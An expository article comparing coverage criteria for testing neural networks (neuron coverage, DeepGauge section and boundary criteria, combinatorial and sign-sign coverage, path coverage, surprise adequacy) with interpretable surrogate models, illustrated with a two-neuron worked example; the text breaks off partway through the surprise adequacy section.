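# Coverage criteria for white-box testing of neural networks, compared with interpretable surrogate models

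## Neural networks, test coverage and surrogate models: the basic notions

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set by training, and only in small part from code that a person wrote. This makes it hard to know how much testing is enough. Engineers partly solve this problem for ordinary software by measuring coverage, which is how much of the program their tests have run. Since 2017, researchers have adapted the idea to neural networks with coverage criteria that measure how much of a network's internal activity a set of test inputs has exercised. Other researchers build a surrogate model, a simpler model that behaves like the network and that people can read. Both groups want to know what a network will do once people rely on it, for instance to steer a car or screen files for malware.

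### Neurons, layers and an example network

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed the first coverage criterion for neural networks. It describes a neuron as a computing unit that applies a function to its inputs and passes the result to other neurons. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, a number giving the strength of that connection. It then adds up the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that input.

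Neurons form layers, and each layer feeds the next, from the input through one or more hidden layers to the output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

The networks that Pei and colleagues tested range from 52 neurons, in a small recogniser of handwritten digits, to 94,059, in an image classifier called ResNet50. Two hidden neurons are enough to explain most of the ideas. The example network takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and computes

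h1 = ReLU(x1 − 0.5)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − 0.5)

It flags the input when h1 + h2 − 0.6 is positive. One can think of x1 and x2 as two warning signs and the flag as an alarm.

Anyone can work out exactly what a network this small does. Neither input can exceed 1, so neither neuron can exceed 0.5. One neuron alone therefore cannot reach the threshold of 0.6, and a flag requires both to be positive. When both are positive, h1 + h2 equals x1 + x2 − 1, which is above 0.6 only if x1 + x2 is above 1.6. Conversely, if x1 + x2 is above 1.6, each input must be above 0.6, so both neurons are positive. The network therefore flags exactly the inputs with x1 + x2 above 1.6. These form a triangle in one corner of the square of all possible inputs, with two sides of length 0.4 and an area of 0.4 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.08, or 8% of the square.

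| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 − 0.6 | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3) | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | no |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | no |
| (0.7, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | no |
| (0.9, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | yes |

The pair of activations in each row is that input's activation trace, the list of activations it produces in a chosen set of neurons. For a real network, the list can have thousands of entries, and nobody can do the algebra above by hand.

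### Why code coverage says little about a network

*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, describes the coverage measures used in ordinary software testing. Statement coverage is the percentage of a program's statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the percentage of its control transfers that they execute, and an "if" has two of these, one for when the condition holds and one for when it fails. For example, if a program replaces x with −x when x is negative and otherwise leaves it unchanged, the single test x = −3 executes every statement but covers only one of the two branches. Tests that cover every branch also cover every statement, so testers say that branch coverage subsumes statement coverage.

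These measures are useful because they reveal what the tests have missed. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program with a fault that appears only on the input 0xdeadbeef, one number out of billions. Random tests will almost never try that input, but a coverage tool will at least show the engineer a line that no test has run.

Now consider the example network as code:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 - 0.5)
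h2 = max(0, x2 - 0.5)
return h1 + h2 - 0.6 > 0
```

The input (0, 0) executes all three lines, so this one test gives 100% statement coverage, even though neither neuron has a positive activation and the network raises no flag. Branch coverage doesn't help, because the code has no branches. A programmer could add branches by writing each ReLU as an "if", but the code of a large network usually computes a whole layer in one operation, using the same few lines for every neuron in it.

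Pei and colleagues compared line coverage with neuron coverage on fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks: recognising digits, classifying images, steering a car, and detecting malware in PDF files and in Android apps. They drew ten test inputs at random for each network and recorded which lines of the Python code ran. Line coverage was 100% on all fifteen. Neuron coverage, a measure they introduced, is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one input. It stayed below 34% on every network.

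Line coverage cannot distinguish a careful test suite from a careless one, because ten arbitrary inputs are enough to maximize it. Pei and colleagues also conclude that neuron coverage is a much better measure of how comprehensive the testing is. Their comparison doesn't fully support this, since a score can be hard to increase and still be unrelated to finding faults.

They do have a good illustration of what code coverage misses. Imagine a classifier that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to the colour red. Very few pictures make both respond strongly. A picture of a clown does, and the network might call it a car. No line of code belongs to clowns, so no report on lines of code could draw attention to the case. (Real neurons are seldom so tidy, and Pei and colleagues warn that one cannot always match a neuron to an object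 or property.)

### What makes a rule a coverage criterion

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) quotes Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt's textbook definition of a coverage criterion as a rule or collection of rules that imposes requirements on a set of tests. The rules must describe those requirements completely and unambiguously. Each requirement is one thing to exercise, or one coverage unit. The definition doesn't restrict these units to lines of code, so a tester can choose others if lines of code are unsuitable. A unit can be a statement in ordinary software, and in a network it may be a neuron, a section of a neuron's range or a combination of neurons.

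*Criteria-based Test Design*, a set of university course slides by Johnson-Matthews, explains coverage scoring with jelly beans that come in six flavours and four colours. Tasting a lemon, a pistachio, a pear and a tangerine bean covers four of the six flavours and all four colours. The coverage level is the number of requirements met divided by the total number of requirements, so the same tasting scores 67% for flavour and 100% for colour. A coverage percentage can therefore be interpreted only if the requirements are known.

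Kim and colleagues argue that the definition commits a criterion to three properties:

- The score never falls when someone adds tests. In symbols, if suite X is contained in suite Y, then f(X) ≤ f(Y). This is monotonicity.
- The score does not depend on the order in which the tests run.
- The score has a known maximum, so that a tester can tell how much remains and when to stop.

These properties are an interpretation of Ammann and Offutt's wording, which doesn't state them explicitly, but older work supports them. Zhu and colleagues report that monotonicity was already central to the axioms for test criteria that Elaine Weyuker proposed in 1986. Their own formal definition maps a set of tests, which has no order, to a number between 0 and 1.

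Any criterion that counts how many units on a fixed list have been exercised has all three properties. A unit stays covered once a test has exercised it, the order of the tests does not matter, and the score cannot exceed the length of the list. Other kinds of score can fall as tests are added. Kim and colleagues consider a score based on the variance of a neuron's activations, that is, on how widely they spread around their mean. Two tests with activations of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite exercises everything that the smaller one did.

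Ignoring any test that would lower the score might fix this, but the score would then depend on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25, and then to 62.5 once +10 and −10 are added. If +10 and −10 come first, it reaches 100 and stays there. Variance also has no general upper limit. Kim and colleagues accept that such a score can still guide a search for new tests, but a developer can't use it to work out what share of the testing is finished.

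Full coverage may be impossible even when a criterion has a known maximum. Suppose a criterion for the example network listed the requirement "raise a flag while h2 is zero". No input can meet it, because h1 alone never reaches 0.6. Testers call such a requirement infeasible. In ordinary software, the usual example is a requirement to execute dead code, which no input can reach. According to Johnson-Matthews, for most criteria no algorithm can detect every infeasible requirement. A score of 90% may therefore mean that the suite has a gap or that the remaining 10% of requirements are infeasible.

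### Coverage and correctness

A coverage score records what the tests exercised. To judge whether the outputs were right, a tester needs a test oracle, which can be a label that a person attached to the input, a specification, or a second model. Zhu and colleagues write that someone must check the outputs, but that the measurement of adequacy does not depend on the result.

Some definitions of coverage also depend on test results. Pezzè and Young (2007) count a suite as satisfying a criterion only if it meets every requirement and all its tests pass. Under this definition, coverage is not monotonic. A suite that satisfies the criterion stops satisfying it when someone adds a failing test, which is strange because that test is the most useful one in the suite. Weyuker found the same conflict in an early criterion based on planted faults and recommended dropping the condition that all tests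 pass.

In the example network, a test suite can achieve full code and neuron coverage and still miss a fault. Suppose the network's owners wanted it to flag every input with x1 + x2 above 1.5. The trained network uses 1.6 instead, so it is wrong on the strip in between, which makes up 4.5% of the square. A suite made of (0, 0) and (1, 1) runs all the code and puts both neurons in their zero and positive states, but the network answers both inputs correctly, so the suite misses the fault. The input (0.8, 0.75) lies in the strip. The network computes 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.05 and fails to flag it. The activations don't show that this answer is wrong, so the tester needs an oracle that applies the intended rule.

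Oracles are hard to obtain for the tasks that people give to networks. Pei and colleagues note that even a security professional will have trouble telling whether a program is malicious without running it. In place of an oracle, they compare the outputs of different networks built for the same task. If two networks classify an input differently, at least one is wrong, and the input is called difference-inducing. This method misses any mistake that all the networks share.

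### How much the tester can see

In ordinary software, black-box testing assumes no knowledge of the implementation, and white-box testing uses its details. For neural networks, a third category, grey-box testing, is also useful. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers and sorted coverage criteria by the access they require. White-box criteria require full access to the network, including its weights and gradients (how fast an output changes as an input or weight changes). Grey-box criteria use partial internal information, typically activations, without weights or gradients. Black-box criteria use only inputs and outputs.

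For the example network, a black-box tester might divide the input square into quarters and put at least one test in each. A grey-box tester would also record h1 and h2. A white-box tester could read the weights and derive the 1.6 rule, as above.

Guo and colleagues classify 73.4% of the criteria as grey-box, 13.9% as white-box and 12.7% as black-box. So most criteria that the literature calls white-box, in the broad sense of using a network's internals, do not use the weights to compute the score. Neuron coverage uses only activations, though Pei and colleagues use gradients to search for new test inputs.

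### Surrogate models

Someone who wants to understand a network as well as test it may prefer to build a model that is easier to read. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, 2019) calls a simple model of a complex one a surrogate model. A typical surrogate is a small decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, that an engineer fits to the network's outputs. Its fidelity is how often, or how closely, its outputs match the network's on a stated set of inputs. Hall advises users always to measure fidelity, because there are few theoretical guarantees that the tree truly represents the network. Fidelity can vary greatly with the set of inputs. A surrogate that never flags anything agrees with the example network on 92% of the square, but on none of the inputs that set off the alarm. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares outputs with the right answers.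 If the owners' intended threshold is 1.5, the same surrogate is right on 87.5% of the square.

Coverage is a score for a test suite, and the tester computes it by running the original network. A surrogate is a second model, and conclusions people draw from it apply to the network only where the two models agree.

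## Counting activated neurons and their combinations

Most coverage criteria for neural networks score a test suite T by the share of coverage units that it exercises. If U is the list of units,

coverage(T) = |{u in U : at least one x in T exercises u}| / |U|

where the bars mean "the number of items in". The criteria differ in what goes into U, from single neurons to whole paths through the network. (Surprise coverage and NLC belong to a separate group that starts from the statistical distribution of activations.)

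### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage has one unit per neuron. With an activation threshold t, the score is

NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

Here N is the set of neurons and out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x. Pei and colleagues' formula has "for all x in T" instead of "for at least one". This is almost certainly a mistake, because they write "at least one input" in the text. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a later paper on generating tests, uses the correct quantifier, requiring that for any hidden neuron there exists a test case that activates it.

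The two versions give different scores. In the example network, the input (1, 0) gives h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0, and the input (0, 1) gives the reverse. With a threshold of 0, these two inputs together achieve 100% neuron coverage. Under the printed formula, (1, 0) alone scores 50%, and adding (0, 1) lowers the score to 0%, because neither neuron is active on both inputs. This breaks the rule that adding tests never lowers a coverage score.

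Neuron coverage is roughly the statement coverage of neural networks. In the lecture slides *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Huang writes each ReLU as an "if" statement whose body runs only when the neuron's sum is positive. A test covers the neuron if it runs that body. No test has to leave the neuron inactive, so the single input (1, 1) covers both neurons in the slides' example network.

Neuron coverage also doesn't measure which neurons are active together. The flag is raised only when both neurons are positive, so neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) raises it. A test set can therefore reach full neuron coverage without ever raising the flag.

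Pei and colleagues have evidence that active neurons carry information about the input. They ran 200 pairs of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, through LeNet-5, a digit recogniser with 268 neurons by their count. An image activated about 84 neurons on average. Pairs showing the same digit shared an average of 74.2 active neurons, compared with 45.9 for pairs showing different digits. They conclude from this that neuron coverage can estimate how many of the network's rules a test suite has exercised.

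I expect some difference of this kind in any working classifier, because its last layer has to respond differently to different digits. More importantly, the coverage score merges the active neurons of all inputs into one set. Once a few varied images have together activated every neuron, the score stays at 100%, even if later images activate new combinations.

### How the settings change the score

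Pei and colleagues use thresholds of 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments and find that coverage falls as the threshold rises. In the example network, the input (0.6, 0.6) gives both neurons an activation of 0.1, so it covers both at a threshold of 0 and neither at 0.25. At 0.75, no input can cover either neuron, because their activations never exceed 0.5.

Scaling is one way around that problem. Where the layers of a network produce values in different ranges, Pei and colleagues rescale the activations of each layer to lie between 0 and 1:

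scaled activation = (activation − min) / (max − min)

The minimum and maximum are those of the layer's own activations. If a tester scales the example network's activations one input at a time, the activations 0.2 and 0.3 on the input (0.7, 0.8) become 0 and 1. The neuron h1 then fails even a threshold of 0, although it is active. On the input (0.51, 0), the activations 0.01 and 0 become 1 and 0, so h1 passes a threshold of 0.75 although it is barely active. A scaled activation shows how a neuron compares with the other neurons in its layer, but indicates little about how strongly it responds. *DeepTest* (2017), which applies neuron coverage to self-driving cars, also scales by layer and then uses one threshold for the whole network.

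The score also depends on what counts as a neuron. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over an image and outputs a grid of numbers, called a channel, which records how well each part of the image matches the filter. A 5-by-5 filter on a 28-by-28 MNIST image produces 24 × 24 = 576 numbers. Pei and colleagues count only 52 neurons in all of LeNet-1, the smallest of their digit recognisers, which implies that they treat each channel as one neuron.

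A tester who counts a filter as one neuron has to reduce its grid of activations to a single value, such as the mean or maximum. Suppose the activation is 0.9 at one of the grid's 576 positions and 0 at the rest. The maximum is 0.9, but the mean is about 0.0016. Both exceed a threshold of 0, but only the maximum exceeds 0.75. If each position were counted as a separate neuron, the same image would cover one of the 576.

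Recurrent networks apply the same neurons at every step of a sequence. *DeepTest* counts each repetition as a separate neuron, so longer sequences have more neurons to cover. Testers can also exclude neurons from the count. When Pei and colleagues timed how long their tool took to reach 100% coverage, they left out fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, because some of those neurons were very hard to activate.

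### Full coverage from two images, or 58% from ten thousand

These settings explain most of an apparent contradiction in the literature. Pei and colleagues found low scores for ten random inputs because they used a threshold of 0.75. On the three networks that recognise digits, ten MNIST images scored between 25.7% and 33.1%. The full test set of 10,000 images covered 57.7% of LeNet-1 (30 of its 52 neurons), 76.4% of LeNet-4 and 83.6% of LeNet-5. The other 22 neurons in LeNet-1 didn't pass the threshold on any image, and a tester can't tell from the score whether the images are too uniform or no input can activate those neurons.

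Other researchers report that high neuron coverage is trivial to achieve. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, state that 25 random inputs give close to 100% coverage. They credit this result to Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, a paper with the same title as Huang's slides. Sekhon and Fleming also ran Pei and colleagues' code with a threshold of 0 and found that two inputs covered all of LeNet-1's neurons, because most inputs activate nearly all of them. This is unsurprising if a channel counts as one neuron, since one matching spot anywhere in the image can then activate it.

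The 25-image result is harder to interpret. According to *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019), the demonstration used 25 random MNIST images and sampled a value between 0 and 0.1 for each inactive neuron. If that description is accurate, the sampling itself would activate those neurons at a threshold of 0, and one image would give the same coverage as 25. The two-input result seems to me better evidence that neuron coverage saturates at low thresholds.

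Sekhon and Fleming give 30.5% as the average neuron coverage of ten random inputs at a threshold of 0. That figure seems inconsistent with two inputs reaching 100%, and it is exactly the mean of the three figures that Pei and colleagues measured at a threshold of 0.75 (32.7%, 33.1% and 25.7%), so the threshold Sekhon and Fleming give is probably wrong.

So a neuron coverage percentage means little unless it comes with its threshold, its scaling rule and its definition of a neuron.

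### Sections, extremes and top neurons

One response is to ask for more than on or off. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, first run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron, low(n) and high(n). They then split this range into k equal sections and make each section a coverage unit. This is k-multisection neuron coverage:

KMNC(T, k) = (number of sections that T reaches, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

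If the example network's training data fill the whole input square, both neurons range from 0 to 0.5, and k = 5 divides each range into sections 0.1 wide. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) put each neuron in its lowest and highest sections, so they cover 4 of the 10 sections, or 40%. The suite has full neuron coverage but misses the middle three sections of both ranges.

Filling the gap doesn't guarantee a flag, however. Consider these five inputs:

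| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 − 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.2) | 0.45 | 0 | −0.15 |
| (0.85, 0.65) | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.1 |
| (0.75, 0.75) | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.1 |
| (0.65, 0.85) | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.1 |
| (0.2, 0.95) | 0 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

Five-section coverage still measures each neuron separately. It is 100% here because each neuron's values fall in all five of its sections, even though the network flags nothing.

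The score depends heavily on k. Each input falls in at most one section per neuron, so a suite needs at least k inputs to reach 100%. Ma and colleagues found that the 10,000 MNIST test images scored 68.5% on LeNet-5 with k = 1,000 and 37.2% with k = 10,000. With k = 10,000, full coverage would require that no two images fall in the same section of any neuron. Even if the activations were spread uniformly at random over each neuron's range, the expected score would be only about 63%.

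For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Ma and colleagues used 5,000 test images. With 10,000 sections, this caps the score at 50%, so the 22.8% they report for the image classifier ResNet50 is nearly half of the possible maximum. They suggest that the ImageNet scores may be lower because the networks are larger and more complex, but the smaller test suite must also be part of the reason.

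DeepGauge also has criteria for activations outside the range seen in training. A neuron has an upper corner region above high(n) and a lower one below low(n). Neuron boundary coverage is the share of all these regions that the tests reach, and strong neuron activation coverage looks only at the upper ones:

NBC(T) = (upper regions reached + lower regions reached) / (2 × |N|)

SNAC(T) = upper regions reached / |N|

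If the training data fill the whole square, no input to the example network can push a neuron's activation outside the range of 0 to 0.5, so strong activation coverage and boundary coverage both stay at 0%. If neither input exceeded 0.9 in training, the highest recorded activation is 0.4, and testing with (1, 0) and (0, 1) raises each neuron to 0.5. Strong activation coverage is then 100%, and boundary coverage is 50%, the highest it can reach here because a ReLU can't go below zero.

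The example also shows that the score depends on the training data as much as on the tests. More varied training data widen the recorded range and lower the score of an unchanged test suite. When Ma and colleagues moved the boundaries outwards by half a standard deviation of each neuron's activations, boundary coverage of LeNet-1 by the ordinary test images fell from 43.3% to 17.3%. With a shift of a whole standard deviation, it fell to 8.7%. A high score isn't clearly desirable, since a tester may achieve it with strange inputs that the deployed network will never receive.

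The remaining DeepGauge criteria rank neurons within a layer. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that were among the k most active in their layer for at least one input:

TKNC(T, k) = |{n in N : n is in the top k of its layer for at least one x in T}| / |N|

Top-k coverage needs neither a threshold nor the training data, but k has to be small compared with the number of neurons in the layer. In the example network, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) together give 100% top-1 coverage, and with k = 2 any single input gives 100%. On LeNet-1, the MNIST test images reached 61.5% coverage with k = 1 and 92.3% with k = 3. The ranking also ignores how strongly neurons activate, so on the input (0.51, 0), h1 counts as the top neuron even though its activation is only 0.01.

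One can instead count top-k patterns, the distinct combinations of top neurons across all layers. This count reflects which neurons are active together, but it can be too sensitive. In Ma and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, 5,000 images produced 4,999 patterns on both networks, even with k = 1. When nearly every input has its own pattern, counting patterns gives almost the same number as counting inputs but takes more computation.

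### Combinations within a layer

Combinatorial testing offers a more controlled way to deal with neurons that act together. In ordinary software, most faults depend on only a few parameters at once, so testers try every setting of every pair or triple of parameters instead of every setting of them all. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, apply this to neurons in a tool named DeepCT. A neuron is on if its activation is above 0 and off otherwise. A group of t neurons in the same layer therefore has 2^t possible on/off configurations, and there are two ways to score them:

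- t-way dense coverage is the share of all configurations, over all groups, that the tests produce.
- t-way sparse coverage is the share of groups for which the tests produce every configuration.

For example, Ma and colleagues take a layer of four neurons and four tests, which produce the patterns 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111. The layer has six pairs of neurons, each with four possible configurations, for a total of 24. The tests produce all four configurations for four of the pairs, so sparse coverage is 4/6, or 67%. The first and third neurons have the same value in every test, as do the second and fourth, so these two pairs produce only two configurations each, and dense coverage is 20/24, or 83%.

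The example network has one pair of hidden neurons, with four possible on/off configurations. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce on/off and off/on, which gives 50% dense coverage and 0% sparse coverage. Adding (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) produces off/off and on/on and raises both scores to 100%, but there is still no flag. On the input (0.6, 0.6), both neurons are only just on, and the network computes 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.4. On/off configurations do not show whether the neurons are positive enough to produce a flag.

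Dense coverage can also make tests look more thorough than they are, because any single input produces one of the four configurations for every pair and so scores 25% on 2-way coverage. Ma and colleagues tested a digit recogniser with five hidden layers of 42 to 84 neurons. They took correctly classified images and made 10,000 random variations of each, changing every pixel by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dense coverage averaged 32.56% and sparse coverage only 1.18%, evidently because small variations of one image produce much the same on/off patterns. Dense coverage reached 99.21% and sparse coverage 97.81% with tests that a solver constructed to produce missing configurations.

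The number of combinations grows quickly with the width of the layers. By my count, that network has 10,710 pairs of neurons within its layers and 42,840 configurations. Using triples instead of pairs would give about 2 million configurations. A single layer of 4,096 neurons has 8.4 million pairs and 33.5 million configurations. One input covers many configurations at once, so the number of tests grows much more slowly. But the tester has to keep a table of the configurations not yet covered and may have to call a solver for each one, and some may be infeasible. Guo and colleagues warn of high computational overhead on large models.

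### Effects of one neuron on the next layer

The combinations above all lie within one layer. A different approach tests whether each neuron can change what happens in the next layer. It comes from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which NASA developed and which aviation guidance prescribes for the most critical software. A decision is a true-or-false choice in a program, and its conditions are the true-or-false parts it depends on. MC/DC requires tests that show that each condition can change the decision by itself.

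Sun and colleagues illustrate this with the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". Its three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

| a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | true |
| false | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | true | false | false |

Each row differs from the one above it in exactly one condition, and the decision changes every time.

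For a neural network, Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons of the previous layer as its conditions. Each coverage unit is a pair made of one condition neuron and one decision neuron. A neuron's sign is positive when its ReLU passes the sum through unchanged, and negative when the ReLU replaces the sum with zero. Two inputs achieve sign-sign coverage of a pair if

- the condition neuron changes sign between them,
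- no other neuron in the condition neuron's layer changes sign, and
- the decision neuron changes sign.

Suppose the output score in the example network is the decision, and its sign is positive when the score is above zero. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1) cover the pair of h1 and the output, because the sum inside h1 goes from −0.5 to 0.5, h2 stays at 0.5, and the score goes from −0.1 to 0.4. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) cover the pair of h2 and the output in the same way. These three inputs give 100% sign-sign coverage, and the network flags (1, 1). Full coverage always requires a flagged input, because the output can't change sign between two inputs unless the network flags one of them.

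Here is how four test suites score under the different criteria:

| Test suite | Neuron coverage, t = 0 | Five-section coverage | On/off pairs (dense) | Sign-sign coverage | Any flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 100% | 40% | 50% | 0% | no |
| the same plus (0, 0), (0.6, 0.6) | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0% | no |
| the five inputs of the section example | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0% | no |
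| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 100% | 40% | 75% | 100% | yes |

(The 60% assumes that an activation of exactly 0.1 belongs to the second section.)

No suite is best on every criterion, and none of them exposes the fault from earlier, where the owners wanted a threshold of 1.5 and the network uses 1.6. Choosing the two inputs of a sign-sign pair as close together as possible doesn't help. For h1, the closest pair is just below (0.5, 1) and just above (0.6, 1). Their sums x1 + x2 are slightly below 1.5 and slightly above 1.6, so they fall on either side of the faulty strip, and the network's output is correct for both.

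Requiring a change of sign can be too strict, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out. A decision may flip because a condition neuron became stronger, with no neuron in its layer switching on or off. Sun and colleagues therefore define three more criteria that replace one or both sign changes with a sufficiently large change in value. The example network can illustrate all four:

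| Criterion | Change in h1 | Change in output | Example inputs | Output scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | sign | sign | (0, 1), (1, 1) | −0.1, 0.4 |
| Value-sign | value | sign | (0.7, 0.8), (0.9, 0.8) | −0.1, 0.1 |
| Sign-value | sign | value | (0.9, 0.2), (0.2, 0.3) | −0.2, −0.6 |
| Value-value | value | value | (0.75, 0.8), (0.6, 0.6) | −0.05, −0.4 |

The tester has to decide what counts as a large change. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's value to grow at least twofold for sign-value coverage and fivefold for value-value coverage. They did not specify the required change in the condition neuron, and they acknowledged that these choices were experimental.

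They also prove that neuron coverage is weaker than sign-sign coverage, meaning that any suite with complete sign-sign coverage also has complete neuron coverage. This holds because a neuron that changes sign between two inputs must be active on one of them. The ordering only concerns full coverage, so it can't be used to decide which of two suites with 80% coverage is better.

The number of pairs is the sum, over adjacent layers, of the product of their sizes. Sun and colleagues trained ten small digit recognisers and used a linear-programming solver to look for the inputs. One network has 378 hidden neurons in five layers and, by my count, about 23,600 pairs, excluding those that involve the input pixels. They report solver times between 0.49 and 0.94 seconds per call, so one call for each pair would take nearly five hours. Two adjacent layers of 4,096 neurons each would have almost 17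 million pairs.

Several methods reduce the number of pairs to test. Sun and colleagues tried keeping only the ten condition neurons with the largest weights for each decision neuron, which would leave about 3,100 pairs in the same network. Coverage and the share of adversarial examples among the tests stayed similar. For VGG16, a large image classifier, they replaced the solver with a gradient-based search, grouped neurons into sets, and sampled just 2,000 pairs of sets. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) also uses whole feature maps, the channels of a convolutional layer, instead of single neurons. These changes make the criteria usable on large networks, but a score over sampled sets of neurons doesn't measure coverage of all the pairs.

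The computation that the condition/decision criteria require has also limited independent evaluation. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) left them out of its main comparison because of their "huge costs" and tried sign-sign coverage only in a small experiment on one network.

Sekhon and Fleming object that DeepCT leaves out the relations between layers and that Sun and colleagues' criteria leave out the combinations within a layer. They propose covering both with triplets of two neurons from one layer and one from the next. Tests should produce all four on/off configurations for each of the three pairs in a triplet. In the example network, h1, h2 and the output form one triplet with 12 configurations, two of which are infeasible because the network cannot raise a flag unless both hidden neurons are on.

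Triplets are much harder to cover than single neurons. On three LeNet networks, 550 generated inputs reached 98.5% neuron coverage on average but only 31% triplet coverage. LeNet-5 has 268 neurons but 651,720 triplets, and updating the coverage took 2.08 seconds on average. Sekhon and Fleming don't regard this as a bottleneck, but the 10,000 MNIST test images would take almost six hours if each needed its own update.

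### Paths through the network

The complete on/off pattern of a network's neurons is the closest equivalent of a program's execution path. The example network has four patterns, because h1 and h2 can each be on or off. A network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2^n patterns, and Huang gives more than 2^10,000 as an example. No test suite could cover that many, so a practical path criterion has to leave most neurons out.

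In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) keep only the neurons that matter for the decision. They argue that existing criteria are either so coarse that a few inputs cover everything or so fine that a huge number of inputs exercise nearly the same logic. Their neuron path coverage starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, which explains a network's output by dividing the output value for the predicted class among the neurons of the previous layer according to their contributions. It repeats this layer by layer back to the input, and the shares in each layer add up to the original value. The neurons with the largest shares in each layer form the input's critical decision path.

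On the input (0.9, 0.8), the example network has h1 = 0.4 and h2 = 0.3. A simple proportional rule would assign 4/7 of the relevance to h1 and 3/7 to h2. Keeping only the more relevant neuron would produce a path through h1 alone, which is misleading because h1 can't raise the flag without h2. The path therefore depends heavily on the cutoff for counting a neuron as critical.

To turn paths into coverage units, Xie and colleagues extract a path for every training input, group the paths within each predicted class into k clusters, and merge each cluster into one abstract path. They then compare each new test input with the abstract path of its cluster. The structural variant, SNPC, measures how similar the input's critical neurons are to those on the abstract path. The activation variant, ANPC, measures how far the input's activations along the abstract path are from those of the training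 inputs. An input can raise coverage by following a different path, or by following a familiar path with different activations.

When Xie and colleagues masked the outputs of the neurons on an input's path, the prediction changed in 98.9% of cases on average, so the network does depend on these neurons. Testers can use neuron coverage without showing any such dependence. It is less clear that two different paths represent two different rules, and this may depend on the number of clusters.

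Clustering keeps the list of units manageable, since ten classes with k clusters each have only 10 × k abstract paths, however many neurons the network has. But the tester must first run the relevance calculation on every training input, 60,000 times for MNIST and more than a million times for ImageNet, and then once for each test. Xie and colleagues describe the overhead of calculating coverage as not very high. The list also comes entirely from the training data, so if a test triggers a kind of decision that no training input did, it can only be recorded as an unusual version of an existing path.

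## Comparing activations with their distribution

Threshold criteria check only whether each activation exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.25. Some researchers instead compare a test's whole activation trace with the traces that other inputs produce.

Activations are continuous, so applying a threshold discards most of the information in them. With a threshold of 0.25, activations of 0.26 and 0.5 count the same. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) also object, in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, that counting reveals little about individual inputs. Five-section coverage divides each neuron's training range into five sections. Any input to the example network whose activations stay within those ranges reaches one section per neuron and scores 20%, however unusual the input is.

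Neurons in a layer also vary together. The suite (0, 0), (1, 1) and the suite (1, 0), (0, 1) both give each hidden neuron the values 0 and 0.5, so a criterion computed separately for each neuron gives both suites the same result. But h1 and h2 rise together in the first suite and move in opposite directions in the second, and only the first suite raises a flag.

Activations are unevenly distributed. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, plotted the activations of a two-neuron layer in a digit classifier and found separate clusters for different digits. An input can land in a gap between clusters, where there is almost no training data, and still be inside each neuron's normal range, so boundary coverage doesn't register it.

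### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo score each input by how far its activation trace lies from those of the training data, a measure they call surprise adequacy. The tester runs all the training inputs through the network and stores their traces, usually from a single layer. For a classifier, the tester compares a new trace only with the traces of training inputs that the network put in the same class, because an image of a digit can be unremarkable in general but strange for a 7.

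The distance-based version is

DSA(x) = dist_a / dist_b

where dist_a is the distance from the trace of x to the nearest training trace of the same predicted class, and dist_b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of any other class. The division compares the new input's distance with the gap between classes.

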